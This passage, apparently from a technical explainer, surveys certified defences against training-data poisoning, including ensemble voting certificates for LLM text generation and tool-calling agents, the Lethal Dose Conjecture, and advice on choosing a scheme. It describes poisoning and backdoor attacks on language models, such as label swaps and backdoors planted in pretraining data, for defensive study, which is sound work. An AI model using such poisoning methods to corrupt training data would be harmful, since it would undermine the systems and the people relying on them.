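So far, certificates for language models have been more practical for fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller and each model starts from a pretrained network. In February 2026, Ghitu and Wicker described deterministic certificates for generated text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They fine-tune one model on each part of a partitioned dataset, and the models vote on every token.

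Text is harder to certify than a single label because each token depends on the ones before it. If an attacker can change the third token, the certificates for all later tokens no longer apply, because they were computed with the original third token in place. The certificate for a whole response is therefore only as strong as the weakest certificate among its tokens.

Many changes to a response are also harmless. An answer that begins "To clean the surface" may be as good as one that begins "You should clean". Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two guarantees. Stability means that the attacker can't change any token. Validity means that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Producing that output usually takes more poison than changing a token, because the attacker has to gather enough votes for that specific output rather than for any alternative.

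Their largest test had AI agents choose which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples, covering 150 tools, into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to insert or delete at least 249 examples to make the system produce a different valid call, which is almost the maximum for 500 parts. The paper describes this as poisoning 0.5% of the data, but its formal definition counts a modified example as two changes, so the guarantee covers only about half as many modifications.

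The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Training took less than two hours on one GPU, but answering one request took 150 seconds, up from 0.3 seconds without the ensemble, because the 500 models ran one after another. Enough parallel hardware could remove the delay. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made answering about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163.

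Ghitu and Wicker also trained ensembles of 20 models on examples of preferred and rejected answers, a common way to make assistants helpful and harmless. With a majority vote, 86–95% of responses, depending on the base model, were guaranteed to keep the same first token if one example was inserted or deleted. With nine insertions or deletions, the range fell to 10–46%. Using a run-off instead of a majority vote raised it to 42–62%.

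Longer passages were much less secure. On average, the majority vote guaranteed about the first six tokens of a response against one change, and less than one token against nine. Validity, the guarantee that an attacker can't force the next token of a chosen harmful answer, lasted longer, for 20 to 25 tokens against one change and eight or nine tokens against nine changes.

Random subsets could certify text in a similar way if the defender divided alpha among the tokens as well as the test inputs. But the difference between the ideal vote and a finite ensemble's vote would matter more, because one close vote early in a response can change the rest of it. This is a good reason to prefer a fixed partition for generated text, at least when users need the same answer each time.

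### What small subsets cost

Both schemes gain robustness by giving each model less data, and accuracy can fall suddenly. When Levine and Feizi split the German traffic sign data into 100 parts instead of 50, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 55.9% because each model had only about nine images of each sign. The median certified size fell from 20 to four, even though the theoretical maximum had doubled.

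Training more models can also take longer, even if the total amount of data stays the same, because each training run takes time to start. Levine and Feizi's 3,000 MNIST models took about 13.5 hours to train on one GPU, twice as long as their 1,200 models trained on larger subsets.

Pretrained features reduce the loss of accuracy, often by a large amount. When all the models shared features learned from unlabelled traffic signs, accuracy was still 95.8% with 400 parts, and the median guarantee covered 176 label flips. Each tool-calling model had fewer training examples than there were tools, so it could hardly have learned the task without pretraining.

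The certificate still doesn't cover the pretraining data. If an attacker had planted a backdoor in the text used to pretrain the tool-calling model, all 500 fine-tuned copies could have inherited it.

### How much poison any defence could tolerate

The Lethal Dose Conjecture suggests that these drawbacks are unavoidable. It limits tolerable poisoning to roughly 1/m of the training set when the best learner needs m clean examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* assumes an attacker who can insert and remove examples and knows what clean data look like.

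Wang, Levine and Feizi show why in one of the cases they prove. A learner has to work out how 100 symbols match 100 names, one to one. It needs on the order of 100 random examples to learn the name of one symbol, because only one in a hundred shows that symbol. An attacker can swap that symbol's name with another's throughout the training set by changing about 2% of the labels. The result looks exactly like clean data in which the two names really are the other way round, so no defence can detect the attack.

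The proof for this case excludes learners given some of the names in advance. Wang, Levine and Feizi also prove the conjecture for a pure memorisation task and for a task where each class forms a round cloud of points, but it remains unproved in general.

If it is true, it doesn't favour either scheme, because random subsets and partitions scale the same way. When the vote is unanimous, the limits are 0.5 n/s for disjoint parts and about 0.69 n/s for random subsets. Finding a learner that needs half as much data would therefore raise the limit more than switching schemes would.

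A nearest-neighbour defence, which classifies an image by the labels of similar training images, tolerated far more poison on CIFAR-10 than a defence that partitions the training data, although its accuracy on clean data was low. Wang, Levine and Feizi used a nearest-neighbour rule as the base classifier in a partition and let each model abstain if its part of the training data contained no similar image. This made the partition about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence, which suggests that the first defence's advantage came from its learner.

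The conjecture concerns attacks on one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates the effect of attacks meant to cause errors everywhere, because the poison that works for one input may be useless for another. A defender who cares only about average accuracy may therefore be able to tolerate more poison than the conjecture suggests.

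### Which guarantee to choose

The thresholds below are for alpha = 0.001 and one test input in a two-class task. They rise when the defender certifies many inputs at once.

- If the attacker can add a trigger that might mislead even a clean model, neither plain vote is enough. Use PECAN or add noise to the test input.
- If the attacker can only flip labels, use disjoint parts when there are fewer than about 60 models or when the winner usually has less than 80% of the vote. Use random subsets when there are around a thousand models and they nearly always agree.
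- If the attacker can insert or delete examples, random subsets are better from about a 60% vote upwards with 1,200 models. Disjoint parts are better for closer votes.
- If the attacker can rewrite examples, use random subsets, unless each example has a permanent identifier that the attacker can't change. In that case, follow the advice for label flips.
- If the attack budget r is more than half the number of models you can afford, a partition can't certify anything. Random subsets can, as long as each contains fewer than about 0.69 n/r examples and the models still learn enough to agree.
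- If users need reproducible answers, the attacker may know the random seed before the data are final, or the system retrains often, use disjoint parts and accept the smaller certificates on lopsided votes.
- If the votes are too close for either scheme, improve the features or the training procedure before adding models. For a partition, a run-off is a cheap improvement when there are more than two classes, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues' analysis of individual models can help against label flips.
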